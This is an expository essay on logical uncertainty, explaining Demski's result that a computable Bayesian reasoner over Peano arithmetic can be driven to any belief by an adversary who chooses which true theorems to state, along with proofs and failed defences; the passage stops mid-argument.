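# Untrollable logical inductors: can an adversary who chooses the statements exploit a mathematician who reasons in probabilities?

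## Uncertainty about mathematics and the limits of computable belief

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from known axioms or programs. More thinking alone could remove it, but a reasoner with limited time often has to act before finishing that thinking. Mathematicians face this uncertainty whenever they call an unproved conjecture likely, and philosophers and mathematicians have tried to describe it with probabilities since at least 1950. One test of such a description is whether the probabilities stay sensible when someone states only theorems but chooses which ones to state. Abram Demski named this practice trolling.

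The usual example is a bet on a distant digit of π. *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) uses the 10^100th digit. Nobody has the computing power to find it, and most people would give each of the ten possible values a probability of about 1/10, so ten cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the digit is a 7. The digit isn't random, since the definition of π determines it. The figure of 1/10 doesn't come from a theorem either, because mathematicians have not proved that the digits of π are evenly distributed. Beliefs about primes work in a similar way. Before anyone has tried any divisors, a reasonable probability that a large number N is prime is 1/ln N, or about 1 in 230 when N is near 10^100.

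In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) contrast uncertainty about mathematics with ordinary empirical uncertainty. Suppose we know what program a computer is running but are unsure of its output. If the output depends on a coin toss we did not see, we have to look at the coin, but if it depends on whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, we can work it out by thinking.

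Standard probability theory can represent uncertainty about the coin but not about the digit. By one of its laws, if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is a 7, as does every other statement, because the digit claim follows from the axioms of arithmetic alone. A reasoner who obeys the law must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. More generally, anyone who satisfies the laws of probability gives every theorem probability 1, however long its shortest proof, a property philosophers call logical omniscience.

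Yuan traces the omniscience to coherence. An assignment P of probabilities to sentences is coherent if tautologies get probability 1, logically equivalent sentences get the same probability, and P(φ) = P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not ψ) for all φ and ψ. By a theorem that Yuan credits to the logician Haim Gaifman, a coherent assignment that gives some axioms probability 1 amounts to a probability distribution over the models of those axioms, which are the mathematical structures where they all hold. A reasoner with such an assignment can be unsure which model is the right one, but a provable sentence holds in all of them, so the digit of π is the same in each.

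Garrabrant and colleagues trace recognition of this problem back at least to Good (1950). In *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence*, Good treated probability as a theory of degrees of belief and asked that it never force its user into a position she would reject after mature consideration. Certainty about a digit nobody has computed looks like such a position. Garrabrant and colleagues credit the philosopher Ian Hacking, writing in 1967, with one of the proposals for relaxing the law. Hacking's version requires B to be at least as probable as A only once the reasoner has proved that A implies B. This allows for uncertainty but doesn't specify what the probabilities should be before the proof is found.

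### Peano arithmetic, consistency and updating

In *All Mathematicians are Trollable*, Demski takes theorems from Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the natural numbers. A theorem is a sentence that PA proves, an anti-theorem is a sentence whose negation PA proves, and an undecidable sentence is one that PA neither proves nor refutes. Everything below assumes PA is consistent, so no sentence is both a theorem and an anti-theorem.

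Hacking's idea suggests requiring only as much consistency as a reasoner can check. A set of sentences is propositionally consistent if the logic of "and", "or" and "not" alone does not produce a contradiction. The sentences "A", "if A then B" and "not B" are inconsistent in this sense, and a program can discover this by trying every combination of true and false for A and B. The same method works for any finite set of sentences. It ignores the internal structure of any statement not built with those connectives, including statements that begin "for every number x". So "every number is a sum of four squares" and "7 is not a sum of four squares" are propositionally consistent, although they contradict each other given the meaning of "every". Full consistency with PA rules out that pair and every other contradiction that PA can derive, but no program can decide in general whether a set of sentences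 has it.

A propositionally coherent prior is an initial assignment of probabilities that obeys the three conditions above, with "tautology" and "equivalent" read in this weaker, checkable sense. It can give a theorem a probability below 1 whenever the proof needs more than truth tables, so it allows doubt about π. The prior is computable if a program can calculate any of its values to any desired accuracy. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* defines a weaker notion, computable approximability, in which a program outputs a sequence of numbers that converges to the right value, but we may not know at any stage how close the latest number is.

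Computable, propositionally coherent priors are easy to construct. One way is to imagine tossing a fair coin to decide the truth of each sentence that propositional logic cannot break into smaller ones, then work out the truth of compound sentences from the results. This prior contains no mathematics beyond truth tables, but the hope is that a reasoner who starts with it will learn from theorems as a Bayesian learns from any other evidence.

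Bayes' rule is easiest to use in terms of odds, where the odds of a hypothesis h are P(h)/P(not h). On learning e, the new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio:

P(h | e) / P(not h | e) = [P(h) / P(not h)] × [P(e | h) / P(e | not h)]

In a comment under Yuan's post, the philosopher David Corfield gives an example where the evidence is mathematical. You have worked out a formula for the area of the curved surface of a cone with its tip cut off, and you are 50% sure of it. A friend points out that when the height is set to zero, the formula gives the correct area for a flat ring. A correct formula is certain to pass this check. Corfield puts the probability that the formula is wrong and still passes at 0.1, so a wrong formula has a 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 chance of passing. The likelihood ratio is 1/0.2 = 5, the odds go from 1:1 to 5:1, and your confidence rises to about 83%. A logically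 omniscient reasoner would have learned nothing from the friend, because the result of the check follows from the formula by algebra.

### No program separates theorems from anti-theorems

This kind of learning is limited because PA's theorems and anti-theorems are recursively inseparable. This means that no program that always halts can answer "yes" to every theorem and "no" to every anti-theorem, even if any answer is allowed on undecidable sentences. Demski uses this fact without proving it, but the proof is short.

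Suppose there were such a program, S. We could use it to build a second program, D, which takes the text of any program p as input. D first writes down the arithmetical sentence "p, when run on its own text, outputs yes", then runs S on that sentence and outputs the opposite of S's answer. Since S always halts, so does D.

Let δ be the sentence "D, when run on its own text, outputs yes". If D outputs yes, then δ is a true statement about the result of a finite computation, and PA can prove it by going through the computation step by step. So δ is a theorem, S answers yes to it, and D, which reverses S's answer, outputs no. If D outputs no, PA can prove that too, so δ is an anti-theorem, S answers no, and D outputs yes. Either way there is a contradiction, so S does not exist.

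It follows that undecidable sentences exist. If there were none, a program could list the proofs in PA until it reached a proof of a given sentence or of its negation. The program would always halt and would separate the theorems from the anti-theorems.

No program can separate the theorems of PA from its anti-theorems, so no computable prior can be fully coherent with PA. Such a prior would assign probability 1 to every theorem and 0 to every anti-theorem, and a program could then separate them by approximating each probability and checking whether it was closer to 1 or 0.

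### Why the theorems of arithmetic together get probability zero

A computable prior also cannot assign even a small positive probability, say one in a million, to all the theorems of PA being true together, so there is no such probability for evidence to raise.

Let t1, t2, t3, … be a list of all the theorems of PA, and let Tn be the conjunction of the first n of them. P(Tn) never increases as n grows, so it approaches a limit c, which is the probability that the theorems are all true. By the lemma, c = 0 for every computable, propositionally coherent prior.

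Suppose c were greater than 0. Since P(Tn) comes as close to c as we like, some n makes c/P(Tn) greater than 3/4. Conditioning on Tn for that n gives a new assignment, Q(φ) = P(φ and Tn)/P(Tn). For any theorem t, P(t and Tn) is at least c, because t and Tn both hold whenever all the theorems hold. So Q(t) is greater than 3/4. If a is an anti-theorem, "not a" is a theorem, so Q(not a) is greater than 3/4 and Q(a) is less than 1/4. But Q is computable, since it comes from P by conditioning on a single fixed sentence. A program could calculate Q(φ) to within 1/8 and answer yes if the result is above 1/2 and no otherwise. It would always halt and would separate theorems from anti-theorems, which no program can do, so c must be 0.

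(The margin of 3/4 is there because a program that knows a number only approximately cannot always tell whether it is above 1/2. Nor does it matter that nobody may know which n is large enough. Some n is, and the program with that Tn written into it exists.)

The coin-tossing prior illustrates the lemma. PA proves "every x equals itself", "every y equals itself" and so on for every variable, but a prior based only on truth tables treats these sentences as independent. It gives the first n of them a joint probability of 1/2^n, which tends to 0 as n grows. A prior that linked these sentences would, by the lemma, still fail somewhere else. In *Is logic epistemically appropriate?*, Demski makes the closely related point that logically consistent outcomes have measure zero under any computable probability distribution, and that being uncertain about logical consequences means putting probability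 on impossible worlds.

The prior can still give every theorem a positive probability. Demski calls a prior weakly non-dogmatic if it gives no theorem of PA probability zero, and the coin-tossing prior meets this condition. A theorem built from k sealed boxes is true for at least one of the 2^k ways their coins can fall, since otherwise it would be a contradiction and PA would be inconsistent. Its probability is therefore at least 1/2^k. A conjunction of finitely many theorems is also a theorem, so under a weakly non-dogmatic prior every P(Tn) is positive and conditioning on any finite set of theorems is well defined. But if a forecaster receives a penalty of −log p each time something happens to which she gave probability p, her total after n theorems is −log P(Tn), which grows without limit. In *All Mathematicians are Trollable*, Demski recalls hearing the result described as a theorem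 that "all mathematicians go to Bayesian hell".

### The two-update problem

A reasoner with a computable prior has to improve its beliefs as proofs come in, and it is not clear that it can do so by Bayesian updating. Demski and Scott Garrabrant ran into this difficulty while designing priors that start from a set of axioms and spread probability over the sentences the axioms leave open. They could take in a new sentence either by conditioning on it with Bayes' rule or by adding it to the axioms and rebuilding the prior. Demski reports in *The Two-Update Problem, Part 1* that the two methods gave different answers in every proposal they tried.

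A toy version of Demski's prior shows that conditioning on a fact can give a different probability from adding it as an axiom. The prior draws sentences at random and keeps each one that is consistent with the axioms and the sentences already kept. A sentence's probability is the chance that it is kept. Suppose the only sentences are A, not A, B and not B, all equally likely to be drawn. With no axioms, A and B each have probability 1/2, independently. Now we learn that A and B are not both true. Conditioning leaves three equally likely cases, and A is true in one of them, so its probability falls to 1/3. If we instead make the new fact an axiom and redraw, A is kept whenever it is drawn first (probability 1/4) and half the time when "not B" is drawn first (another 1/8). It is excluded when "not A" or B is drawn first, so its probability is 3/8.

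For a finite set of axioms, one can remove the discrepancy by defining the prior with axioms as the axiom-free prior conditioned on those axioms. Demski thinks this misses the point. A program that approximates such a prior still has to take in proofs as it finds them, and that step did not look like conditioning in any of the designs he and Garrabrant considered.

Perhaps updating on a proof should not work like conditioning, but Demski cites Paul Christiano's paradox of ignorance as a reason to worry if it doesn't. Two reasoners share a prior and want to know whether every number has some checkable property. Suppose that every number does, though PA cannot prove it. Both have a machine that checks numbers one at a time, more slowly as the numbers get larger. The reasoner with more computing power has already proved the small cases, so it assigns them probability 1 and learns nothing when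 the machine confirms them. The weaker reasoner can quickly condition on those cases and grow more confident of the general claim. Unless proving a case raises confidence in the general claim as much as observing it would, less computing power can leave a reasoner better informed. Demski says the argument is far from a formal proof, and Christiano suggested several ways to resolve the paradox.

A follow-up post, also titled *The Two-Update Problem*, gives a weaker requirement than full agreement between the updates. If we add only consequences of φ as axioms, the probability of φ should not go down. Conditioning always meets this requirement, because φ makes its consequences certain and the likelihood ratio is therefore at least 1. The post proves that Demski's prior also meets it and sketches how a rival design, the Worst Case Bayes prior, fails.

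The direct remedy is to start with a prior that is ignorant of logic and treat each proof as evidence. *The Two-Update Problem, Part 2* tries this with a prior that gives every sentence probability 1/2, independently of the rest. Suppose φ is proved to imply ψ, a sentence that appears in no earlier proof. This rules out the case in which φ is true and ψ is false, so the probability of φ falls from 1/2 to 1/3. There are always more such implications to prove, so the probability of φ never settles on a value strictly between 0 and 1. Demski concluded that this prior was too simple and turned to Solomonoff's, which feeds random bits to a universal computer and here reads the output as a list of truth values. Consistent lists have probability zero under this prior too. Benja Fallenstein proposed giving the computers an oracle that determines which programs halt. Consistent lists then have positive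 probability, but no program can even approximate the resulting prior.

*The Two-Update Problem, Part 3* looks for probabilities that a program can approximate. If the random machines only have to list sentences they assert, one of them can list all the theorems of logic. But a machine may list neither X nor not X, so the probabilities of the two can add up to less than 1, and machines that don't have to assert either one learn badly. "Backup machines" answer every question and may change an answer, but only a bounded number of times. They give logic a positive probability, but Demski did not know whether a program could approximate the probabilities that result from conditioning on logic.

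Logical inductors, whose probabilities are market prices that no efficient trader can exploit, drop the requirement that learning from a proof be a Bayesian update. A Bayesian who keeps that requirement and uses a computable prior has to condition on theorems one at a time, in whatever order they arrive. By the lemma, all the theorems together have probability 0, so the ratio P(φ and all theorems)/P(all theorems) is 0/0. If the denominator were positive, the probability of φ would approach this ratio in any order that eventually covered all the theorems, so the order would not matter in the end.

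## How true theorems can be chosen to push a Bayesian's beliefs anywhere

With a computable prior the order can matter, and whoever controls the order can control what the reasoner believes. A troll, in Demski's sense, is an adversary who states only theorems but chooses which ones to state and in what order. A reasoner is trollable if a troll can drive the probability of an undecided sentence as near to 0 or 1 as it likes, as often as it likes. "Undecided" means only that the theorems stated so far don't settle the sentence by truth tables. It covers sentences that PA neither proves nor refutes, and also theorems and anti-theorems that the reasoner has not yet recognised. In a later post, *An Untrollable Mathematician*, Demski says that this failure to converge is about as bad as it could be. (The Troll Bridge problem in decision theory shares only the word.)

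The result dates from 2016, though some link lists date *All Mathematicians are Trollable* to January 2018. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute listed the post as new in its June 2016 newsletter (MIRI, 2016), and Demski had published a follow-up by 20 May that year.

### The conditions

The theorem is about a reasoner whose prior P is computable, propositionally coherent and weakly non-dogmatic (it gives no theorem of PA probability 0). The reasoner updates directly on each theorem s it hears, replacing P(φ) with P(φ | s) for every sentence φ. It doesn't condition on PA proving s, or on somebody having chosen to mention s.

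For any sentence a to which such a reasoner gives a probability strictly between 0 and 1, a troll can find theorems that push that probability as low or as high as the troll likes. Demski credits the proof mainly to Scott Garrabrant. The longer proof that takes up most of the post developed from this one and deals with a reasoner who conditions on provability.

### Unwelcome consequences

The proof starts from the familiar experience that learning what an axiom implies can make someone doubt it. Demski's example is the axiom of choice, which says that for any collection of non-empty sets, however large, there is a way to pick one element from each. The axiom sounds harmless, but Stefan Banach and Alfred Tarski used it in 1924 to prove that a solid ball can be cut into finitely many pieces and reassembled into two balls of the original size.

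Suppose a student is 90% sure of the axiom and thinks that, if it is true, there is a 1 in 5 chance that balls can be doubled in this way. She therefore gives probability 0.72 to the case where the axiom is true and balls can't be doubled. The Banach–Tarski theorem rules out that case. That leaves 0.18 for the axiom and the original 0.1 for its negation, so her confidence in the axiom falls to 0.18/0.28, or about 64%.

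Learning that x implies y therefore tends to lower the probability of x and raise the probability of y. A troll who wants to lower the probability of a sentence can look for surprising things that it implies, and one who wants to raise it can look for surprising things that imply it. Banach and Tarski had to work to find their consequence, but a troll can use any theorem t of PA that the reasoner doubts, because PA also proves "a implies t" for every sentence a, even one unrelated to t.

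### The halving step

Let a be a sentence with 0 < P(a) < 1. The troll looks for a theorem t with P(t | a) at most 1/2.

Such a theorem exists because the theorems and anti-theorems of PA are recursively inseparable, meaning that no program can separate them. Suppose instead that every theorem had a probability above 1/2 given a. Every anti-theorem would then have a probability below 1/2, because its negation is a theorem. A program could therefore separate the two by calculating P(s | a) for any sentence s and checking whether it was above 1/2.

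The troll now announces "a implies t". If a is false, this statement is automatically true, so its probability given "not a" is 1. If a is true, the statement is true exactly when t is, so its probability given a is P(t | a). The likelihood ratio is P(t | a)/1, and Bayes' rule gives

P(a | a implies t) / P(not a | a implies t) = [P(a) / P(not a)] × P(t | a)

Since P(t | a) is at most 1/2, the odds of a fall by at least half.

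The troll can then repeat this, because the reasoner's new probabilities meet the same conditions as the old ones. They are computable, since a program can calculate P(φ and (a implies t)) and divide by P(a implies t), which is a fixed positive number. They are propositionally coherent, since conditioning preserves the laws of probability. They are also weakly non-dogmatic, because if s is a theorem, so is "s and (a implies t)". The old prior gave that conjunction a positive probability, so the new one gives s a positive probability. By inseparability, there is therefore another theorem that the reasoner doubts given a, and announcing that a implies it halves the odds again. After n announcements the odds are at most 1/2^n of what they were.

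To raise the probability of a, the troll picks an anti-theorem c with P(c | not a) at least 1/2 and announces "c implies a", which PA proves because it refutes c. The announcement is certain to be true if a is true, but has probability at most 1/2 if a is false, because it is then true only when c is false. Conditioning on it therefore at least doubles the odds of a. This is the halving step applied to "not a", since "c implies a" has the same truth table as "not a implies not c", and "not c" is a theorem.

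The argument that t exists needs some slack, like the margin of 3/4 in the earlier proof about all the theorems together, because a program that only approximates P(s | a) cannot always tell whether it is above 1/2. If every theorem had a probability above 0.51 given a, every anti-theorem would have one below 0.49, and a program could separate the two by calculating P(s | a) to within 0.01, which no program can do. So some theorem has a probability of at most 0.51 given a, and announcing that a implies it multiplies the odds of a by at most 0.51. Ten such announcements take even odds to at most about 1 to 840, where exact halving would give 1 to 1,024. Demski notes in his follow-up, *You Can't Beat a Troll by Predicting It*, that the troll doesn't depend on the figure of 1/2.

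The margin also means the troll can be a computer program. It needs a copy of the program that calculates P. It can list the theorems of PA and estimate P(t | a) for each one, improving its earlier estimates as it goes, until it finds a theorem whose probability is definitely below 0.52.

A troll willing to make long announcements does not need the slack. The probability of Tn, the conjunction of the first n theorems of PA, tends to 0 as n grows. P(Tn | a) is at most P(Tn)/P(a), so it also tends to 0. The troll can therefore push the probability of a as low as it wants with the single announcement "a implies Tn", for a large enough n.

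Another gap affects the troll's ability to reverse direction. Weak non-dogmatism keeps the probability of every theorem above 0, but it does not constrain the probabilities of other sentences. Suppose a is undecidable and the prior gives "a and t" probability 0. Announcing "a implies t" would then reduce the probability of a to 0, and no later announcement could raise it. *You Can't Beat a Troll by Predicting It* avoids this with a stronger assumption, that a probability is 0 only when coherence forces it to be. The coin-tossing prior meets this condition. An undecidable sentence and its negation are each consistent with all the theorems of PA, so under the stronger assumption the troll can never push the probability of either to 0.

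### An example with numbers

Let a be the sentence of arithmetic that expresses "PA is consistent". PA cannot prove a, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, and cannot refute a either, since PA proves only truths about the natural numbers. The coin-tossing prior assigns probability 1/2 independently to a and to each of the theorems "every x equals itself", "every y equals itself" and so on. Call these theorems t1, t2, t3, ...

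The troll announces "if PA is consistent, then every x equals itself". This lowers the reasoner's odds that PA is consistent from 1:1 to 1:2, so the probability falls to 1/3. The same announcement about y lowers the odds to 1:4 and the probability to 1/5, and a third announcement lowers the probability to 1/9. After ten announcements, the odds are 1:1,024 and the probability is 1/1,025.

The troll then starts pushing the probability back up. It takes a variable z that it hasn't used yet and announces "if some z does not equal itself, then PA is consistent". The odds double to 1:512. Ten such announcements bring the probability back to 1/2, and ten more take it to 1,024/1,025. All thirty of the troll's statements are true, and none contains any real information about whether PA is consistent. Because each announcement doubles or halves the odds, fourteen are enough to take a reasoner from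 99% to below 1%.

The troll gets this result by announcing "if a, then t1" when it knows t1, which is a stronger statement. If the troll had announced t1 itself, the reasoner's probability for a would not have changed, because the prior treats a and t1 as independent. A later proof of t1 cancels the effect of the weaker statement, because t1 already implies it. After the first ten announcements, a proof of t1 would raise the probability of a from 1/1,025 to 1/513, and proofs of all ten theorems would return it to 1/2.

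But the reasoner remains vulnerable no matter how many theorems it learns. Its probabilities still meet the conditions of the proof, so there are always other theorems that it doubts, and the troll can use those.

### Lasting and temporary damage

A troll can do this forever, to every undecidable sentence at once, while also teaching the reasoner every theorem of PA. Demski gives a schedule for doing this to a reasoner who conditions on provability, and a similar one works here. The troll goes through an ordinary list of the theorems of PA and pauses after each one. At the nth pause, it takes the first n sentences, in some fixed order, that are still undecided, and pushes the probability of each in turn below 1/n and then above 1 − 1/n. Every theorem eventually appears in the ordinary list and has probability 1 from then on. The troll eventually reaches every undecidable sentence, and the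 sentence's probability then swings between values closer and closer to 0 and 1 and never converges.

The troll can also push beliefs about sentences that PA does decide, as long as it acts before the proof arrives. Demski makes this point in *All Mathematicians are Trollable* to answer the objection that beliefs about undecidable sentences don't matter because no proof will ever show them to be wrong. For example, "Every number is a sum of four squares" is a theorem of PA, and the coin-tossing prior gives it probability 1/2. After ten announcements the reasoner gives it 1/1,025 and would sell, for about a tenth of a cent, a ticket that pays a dollar if it is true. A proof corrects the error, but it may not arrive for a long time. No program can calculate for every sentence how long its shortest proof might be, because we could then decide whether any sentence was a theorem by checking every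 proof up to that length.

Demski worries less about hostile outsiders than about mathematicians who troll themselves. A reasoner that searches for its own proofs has to find them in some order, and a bad order does the same harm whether or not anyone chose it. Suppose a theorem prover follows a chain of reasoning and shows that s1 implies s2, that s2 implies s3, and so on up to s10. Under the coin-tossing prior, each of these sentences starts with probability 1/2. The nine implications leave eleven equally likely cases, in which the first k sentences are false and the rest are true, for k from 0 to 10. The first sentence is true in only one of these cases and the last is true in ten, so their probabilities are now 1/11 and 10/11. The difference comes entirely from their positions in the chain.

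The order of announcements can also be harmless by luck. If every announcement of the form "a implies t" came with a matching one of the form "not a implies t′", where t′ is another theorem that the reasoner gives even odds, the probability of a would keep moving between 1/2 and 1/3 without becoming extreme. An ordinary reasoner's proof search doesn't guarantee this balance. Demski asks what principles, if any, a reasoner should follow in deciding which proofs to look at next. He found the question troubling partly because earlier results on logical uncertainty had needed few assumptions about the order in which a theorem prover worked.

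### Why the reasoner is certain that its beliefs will settle

The trolled reasoner is a Bayesian whose probabilities never converge, which seems to conflict with well-known theorems about Bayesian learning. Gong, Kadane and colleagues (2020), in *Deceptive Credences*, describe a familiar defence of subjective Bayesianism that rests on such theorems. Under a variety of conditions, Bayesians who don't start out certain will converge on the truth as evidence accumulates, with probability 1 over the possible histories of evidence. Even when convergence to the truth isn't guaranteed, a Bayesian who expects to learn the answers to a fixed list of questions is certain that each of its probabilities will approach some limit.

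The certainty arises because a Bayesian's current probability is the average of the probabilities it expects to have later. Take the first question in the example, whether a implies t1. The reasoner gives probability 3/4 to yes, which would lower the probability of a to 1/3, and 1/4 to no, which would raise it to 1, because a would have to be true and t1 false. The average is 3/4 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 1 = 1/2, the probability it started with. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale, and by the martingale convergence theorem, a martingale confined between 0 and 1 approaches a limit with probability 1.

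A short calculation shows why for wide swings like the troll's. Suppose the probability of a is now p. The chance that it ever reaches a higher value q is at most p/q, since otherwise its expected value would be more than p. In the example, the chance of climbing from 1/1,025 to 1,024/1,025 is therefore at most 1/1,024. The coin-tossing prior gives exactly 1/1,024 to the event that all twenty of the troll's upward announcements are true. The fall back to 1/1,025 has the same small chance, as does each later swing. The reasoner gives ten such swings in a row a probability of 1/2^100, or about 1 in 10^30, and an endless series a probability of 0.

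The troll brings about every one of these swings, which is compatible with the convergence theorem because the theorem's "with probability 1" refers to the reasoner's own prior. A prior spreads probability over complete assignments of true and false to the sentences of arithmetic, most of which contradict PA somewhere. The theorem says that the assignments under which the reasoner's beliefs never settle have a total probability of 0. Under any computable prior, the assignments that make every theorem of PA true also have a total probability of 0, so it is possible that the beliefs never settle under any of them. Once the troll has chosen its announcements, this is what happens, because if every theorem is true, the answer to each of the troll's questions is yes, and a series of yeses keeps moving the probability of sentence a up and down.

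When a Bayesian learns from coin tosses or measurements, it is usually reasonable to ignore a set of outcomes with probability 0, since there is no particular reason to expect the data to fall there, whereas in mathematics we know in advance that it will. The reasoner expects to hear answers such as "a is true and t1 is false" a quarter of the time, but it never hears them, because the troll states only theorems. It keeps expecting them, and its confidence that its beliefs will settle depends on that expectation.

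*On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* explains that, in general, the standard convergence results apply only if the prior's assumptions hold in the situation at hand. If a prior divides its probability among a countable list of hypotheses and one of them is true, the Bayesian converges with probability 1. A statistician who suspects that the true hypothesis is missing from her list could start again with a longer one. For the mathematician, the missing hypothesis is that all the theorems of PA are true together, and no computable prior can give it positive probability.

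## Defences that fail: updating on provability and predicting the adversary

The reasoner in the halving argument conditions on each theorem t it hears. It could instead condition on the fact that PA proves t. Demski was designing a reasoner of this kind when he found the trolling result, and it turned out to be trollable too, though under different conditions. A reasoner could also try to predict the troll's announcements, so that it learns nothing new from them, or try to prove the theorems before the troll states them.

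### Updating on provability

Here □s stands for the arithmetical sentence "PA proves s", and ◊s, short for ¬□¬s, stands for "PA does not refute s". A reasoner whose only logic is truth tables sees no connection between s and □s. It lacks the principle "if □s, then s", so learning that PA proves s need not change its opinion of s.

PA cannot prove this principle in general. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "if □s, then s" only when it already proves s. If s is a contradiction, the principle amounts to the claim that PA is consistent, which PA cannot prove. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* describes a logic called GL, after Gödel and Löb, which captures exactly what PA can prove about its own provability using □ and the propositional connectives. *Semantical cut-elimination for the provability logic of true arithmetic* (Kashima and Kato, 2022) defines a stronger logic,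 GLS. It consists of the theorems of GL, every sentence of the form "if □s, then s", and whatever follows from these by modus ponens (from A and "A implies B", infer B). GLS captures what is true about provability in PA, including truths that PA cannot prove. It has no rule for inferring □s from s, because such a rule would lead from "PA is consistent", a theorem of GLS, to "PA proves that PA is consistent", which is false.

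A program can decide whether a formula is a theorem of GLS. Programs can already do this for GL, and a formula is a theorem of GLS exactly when GL derives it from the instances of "if □s, then s" for the finitely many □s that occur in it. A prior can therefore be both computable and GLS-coherent, meaning that it satisfies the usual coherence conditions with truth tables replaced by GLS. Such a prior still doesn't account for the internal structure of statements about "every number", and neither do truth tables.

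Demski built such a prior in *Naturalistic Logical Updates*. It samples sentences as his earlier prior did, but uses GLS to check whether each is consistent with those already kept. GL would not have been enough, because □s and "not s" are consistent in GL. Under the new prior, P(s | □s) = 1, so a reasoner that learns that PA proves s accepts s, whether the proof came from its own theorem prover or from another machine running the same logic. Demski called such updates naturalistic. They remove Christiano's paradox of ignorance and solve the two-update problem, because updating on a proof becomes ordinary conditioning. Demski also wanted a reasoner to endorse the way its later self will learn, for reasons of decision theory. The post left open whether the reasoner's beliefs would converge as it learned more theorems.

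### Trolling a reasoner who conditions on provability

Demski's Theorem 1 concerns a reasoner with a computable, weakly non-dogmatic, GLS-coherent prior. If the reasoner gives ◊a a probability strictly between 0 and 1, PA has a theorem that at least halves the odds of ◊a when the reasoner learns that PA proves it.

As before, the troll uses a theorem of the form "a implies t". It needs a theorem t for which P(□(a implies t) | ◊a) is at most 1/2. Suppose there were none, so that this probability was above 1/2 for every theorem. Let c be an anti-theorem. Then "not c" is a theorem, so the reasoner gives a probability above 1/2 to PA proving "a implies not c". If PA also proved "a implies c", it would refute a, and ◊a excludes that. So the probability that PA proves "a implies c", given ◊a, must be below 1/2. A program could then separate theorems from anti-theorems by calculating P(□(a implies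 s) | ◊a) for any sentence s, which is impossible. (The figure of 1/2 needs the same small margin for approximation as in the original halving step.)

The troll shows the reasoner that PA proves "a implies t". If PA refutes a, it also proves this, because a refuted sentence implies everything. Let ◊a be the statement that PA does not refute a. Conditional on ◊a, the reasoner gave the announcement a probability of at most 1/2, so Bayes' rule cuts the odds of ◊a by at least half. GLS contains "if a, then ◊a", so a can never be more probable than ◊a, and repeated halvings eventually lower the probability of a too. To raise the probability of a, the troll does the same to "not a".

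This proof differs slightly from Demski's, which relies on a lemma that some theorem t has P(◊t | ◊a) at most 1/2. The lemma's proof reverses an inequality. Since □¬c implies ◊¬c, ◊¬c is at least as probable as □¬c, but the proof concludes the opposite. The lemma is also false for some priors. For example, suppose a reasoner is 90% sure that PA proves nothing beyond what GL alone yields. For every theorem t, it gives a probability of at least 0.9 to PA not refuting t, even given ◊a for any undecidable a. The argument above doesn't use the lemma, so Theorem 1 still holds.

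The new conditions protect some sentences. If a reasoner conditions on the theorems themselves, a troll can move P(a) whenever it is strictly between 0 and 1. When the reasoner conditions on provability instead, under Theorem 1, the troll can lower P(a) only if the reasoner thinks PA might refute a, and raise it only if the reasoner thinks PA might prove a. The troll can no longer move "PA is consistent", which it pushed to 1/1,025 and back in the earlier example. That sentence is a theorem of GLS, so the reasoner is certain of it, and is also certain that PA doesn't prove it.

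But even a small suspicion that PA refutes a sentence leaves it unprotected. Suppose the reasoner thinks there is a 10% chance that PA proves a conjecture, a 10% chance that PA refutes it and an 80% chance that it does neither. The odds that PA does not refute the conjecture are 9:1. Ten halvings reduce them to 9:1,024, so the reasoner becomes about 99% sure that PA refutes it. If the initial chance of a refutation had been one in a million, 27 halvings would have made the reasoner just as sure.

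Demski's Theorem 2 shows that a troll can manipulate the probabilities of some undecidable sentences in both directions, no matter how many theorems the reasoner learns. Suppose there were no such sentences. Then a program could take any sentence s, follow the reasoner's updates, and wait until the probability of □s or □¬s reached 0. If PA proves s, it also proves □s, so weak non-dogmatism keeps the probability of □s above 0. The same holds for ¬s and □¬s. The program could answer "no" if the probability of □s reached 0 and "yes" if that of □¬s did. This would separate the sentences PA proves from those it refutes, which no program can do. So for some sentences neither probability ever reaches 0, and a troll can move their probabilities back and forth forever, ever closer to 0 and 1.

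This argument works only if a program can recognise when a probability is exactly 0, which a program that only approximates probabilities cannot do. Demski's own prior meets this condition, because it gives a sentence probability 0 only when GLS rules the sentence out, which a program can check. But another prior might give □s a probability that shrinks with the length of the shortest proof of s and is 0 if s has no proof. A program can approximate these values without being able to tell which of them are 0. Theorem 2 doesn't cover such a prior, and Theorem 1 would let a troll lower the probability of a only when PA refutes a. Demski does not discuss priors of this kind. His result defeats the reasoner he built, but it does not show that every reasoner who conditions on provability will waver forever.

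Demski later gave up on GLS-coherence for other reasons as well. In *Questioning GLS-Coherence* he points out that having a proof of s is not the same as □s being true. The prior allows a future in which the reasoner has a proof of s but □s is false, so something outside the prior has to connect the two. He also judged that GLS-coherence solved the two-update problem but lacked essentially every other good property people had wanted from logical updates. Miëtek Bak suggested replacing □s with statements that name a particular proof. *Arithmetical and set-theoretic semantics of the logic of problems and propositions* (Onoprienko and Vereshchagin, 2026) describes such a notation, t:F, meaning "t is a proof of F", from the school of the logician Sergei Artemov. Demski thought Bak's suggestion might suit naturalistic updates, but he did not work out whether it would help against trolls.

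### Predicting the troll

When Demski published the trolling result, he still hoped for a prior that could withstand any troll with less computing power than the reasoner, though he thought it unlikely. A powerful reasoner might predict what the troll would say. If it already gives an announcement a probability close to 1, hearing the announcement should barely change its other beliefs. In May 2016 Demski argued that this defence fails even against very simple trolls.

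The troll can drive the odds to 0 without halving them each time, as long as the product of its likelihood ratios tends to 0. This can happen even if each ratio is closer to 1 than the last. Suppose the ratios are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. The 99th announcement, with a ratio of 99/100, barely changes the odds, but the first 99 together divide them by 100. If the ratios were instead 1/2, 3/4, 7/8, 15/16 and so on, their product would never fall below about 0.29. So predicting the announcements can protect the reasoner, provided the reasoner's confidence in them approaches certainty fast enough.

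Now let the troll go through a list of all the theorems of PA, t1, t2, t3, …, announcing "a implies t1", then "a implies t2", and so on. Take first the reasoner who conditions on the announcements themselves. The likelihood ratio of each announcement is the probability of the next theorem, given a and the theorems already used. By the chain rule of probability, the product of the first n ratios is

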